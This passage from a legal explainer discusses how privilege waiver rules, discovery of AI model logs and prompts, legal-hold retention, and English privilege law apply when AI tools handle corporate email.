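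Rule 502(b) covers only disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. If Harlan Foods had only threatened to sue, state law would normally decide whether the disclosure waived privilege, and the states' tests vary. In a federal case, the parties can get stronger protection by asking the judge at the start for an order under Rule 502(d) that disclosures connected with the case do not waive privilege. Such an order can protect a company regardless of the precautions it took, and it should be worded to cover stray emails as well as formal document production.

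The thread also has to be privileged to begin with. Law360's *Atty DQ Over Inadvertent Doc Disclosure Overturned* describes a California case in which defence lawyers received damaging documents through an accidental Dropbox link. An appeals court reversed their disqualification because the documents weren't privileged. Privilege covers what in-house counsel wrote about the tests but not the tests themselves, so Harlan's lawyer may still ask the manufacturer's engineer under oath how fast the units ran.

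Even if Rule 502(b) fully preserves the privilege, Harlan's lawyer still knows the $120,000 figure. If an outside firm's assistant sent the thread, the firm has also breached its duty of confidentiality, even though the privilege survived.

An assistant also needs a rule for privileged email that the other side sends by mistake. If Harlan's lawyer accidentally sends the manufacturer a privileged thread, an assistant that summarises all incoming mail will have read it before any lawyer can decide not to. The assistant should stop reading as soon as a message from opposing counsel appears to contain the other side's legal advice, show only the sender and subject line, and pass the message to a lawyer.

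### Can the other side get the assistant's logs?

An assistant's logs can contain the user's instructions, the emails it opened, its summaries and its rejected drafts. Much of this is ordinary business material, which an opponent in a lawsuit can usually demand if it is relevant.

Summaries are especially risky because they create a second account of the same events. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) discusses an August ruling in which a Delaware court had both the official minutes and AI transcripts of the same board meetings. Mailbox summaries could cause the same problem. A general counsel might write, "Let's find out whether the delay actually costs us anything," and the assistant might summarise this as "GC not concerned about the delay," which could help the supplier in a dispute.

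Logs of work on a lawsuit have better protection. Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York* describes *Assini v. Hayward*, in which the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for their opponent's entire ChatGPT history on the case. The court quashed the subpoena. But the protection covers only what someone prepared for litigation. Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court* reports that the judge in the Texas case read the withheld chats privately and ordered the company to hand over certain pages that did not qualify.

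According to ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026), the Texas judge also ordered the executive to identify every document from the other side that he had fed into the tool. A person who uploaded twelve files can probably do that. But if an assistant reads a whole mailbox, the company would need a log of everything the assistant opened. A company that turns off logging to avoid creating evidence could therefore be unable to obey such an order.

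Expert witnesses have less protection. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes an environmental lawsuit over a fuel terminal in Connecticut, in which the plaintiff's expert used GPT-4o "as a sieve" to find relevant documents. In November 2026, a district judge upheld an order to disclose the prompts that she and her team had used. The ruling rests partly on a rule that experts who testify must disclose the basis for their opinions, so it doesn't make a general counsel's own emails subject to disclosure. It could matter if a general counsel uses an AI assistant to choose which emails such an expert will see.

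A company should delete logs on a fixed schedule and suspend the schedule when it issues a legal hold. The hold notice should name the assistant's logs, including any that the provider keeps, because a provider that automatically deletes logs after 30 days will keep doing so even when a lawsuit is coming. The company should keep lawyers' drafts for a dispute in a separate workspace, so that it can hand over routine logs without first removing privileged material.

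### English law

England and Wales divide privilege differently. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client. Litigation privilege extends to communications with other people and to a party's own preparation, if the party reasonably expected litigation and that litigation was their dominant purpose. Heppner might have done better on one point before an English court, because litigation privilege doesn't require a lawyer to have asked for the work. He would still have had to show that his exchanges with Claude were confidential.

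When no lawsuit is expected, English law can give companies less privilege protection than US law does. Since the Court of Appeal's 2003 decision in *Three Rivers (No 5)*, only employees whom the company has authorised to seek legal advice count as the "client". If an assistant collects warehouse workers' accounts of a late shipment and forwards them to in-house counsel, those accounts may not be privileged in England, though they often would be in the United States.

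English law is more permissive about sharing in confidence. A company can show a privileged document to a third party on confidential terms and keep its privilege against everyone else. This rule suits a business contract with an AI provider quite well.

It is also more lenient towards a sender who makes an obvious mistake. If a party accidentally lets the other side inspect a privileged document during a case, the other side may use it only with the court's permission. Judges usually refuse permission when a reasonable solicitor would have seen the error, for example in a thread where opposing counsel names a settlement limit. Because the test depends mainly on what the recipient should have realised, the manufacturer would have less need to justify how it had set up its assistant.
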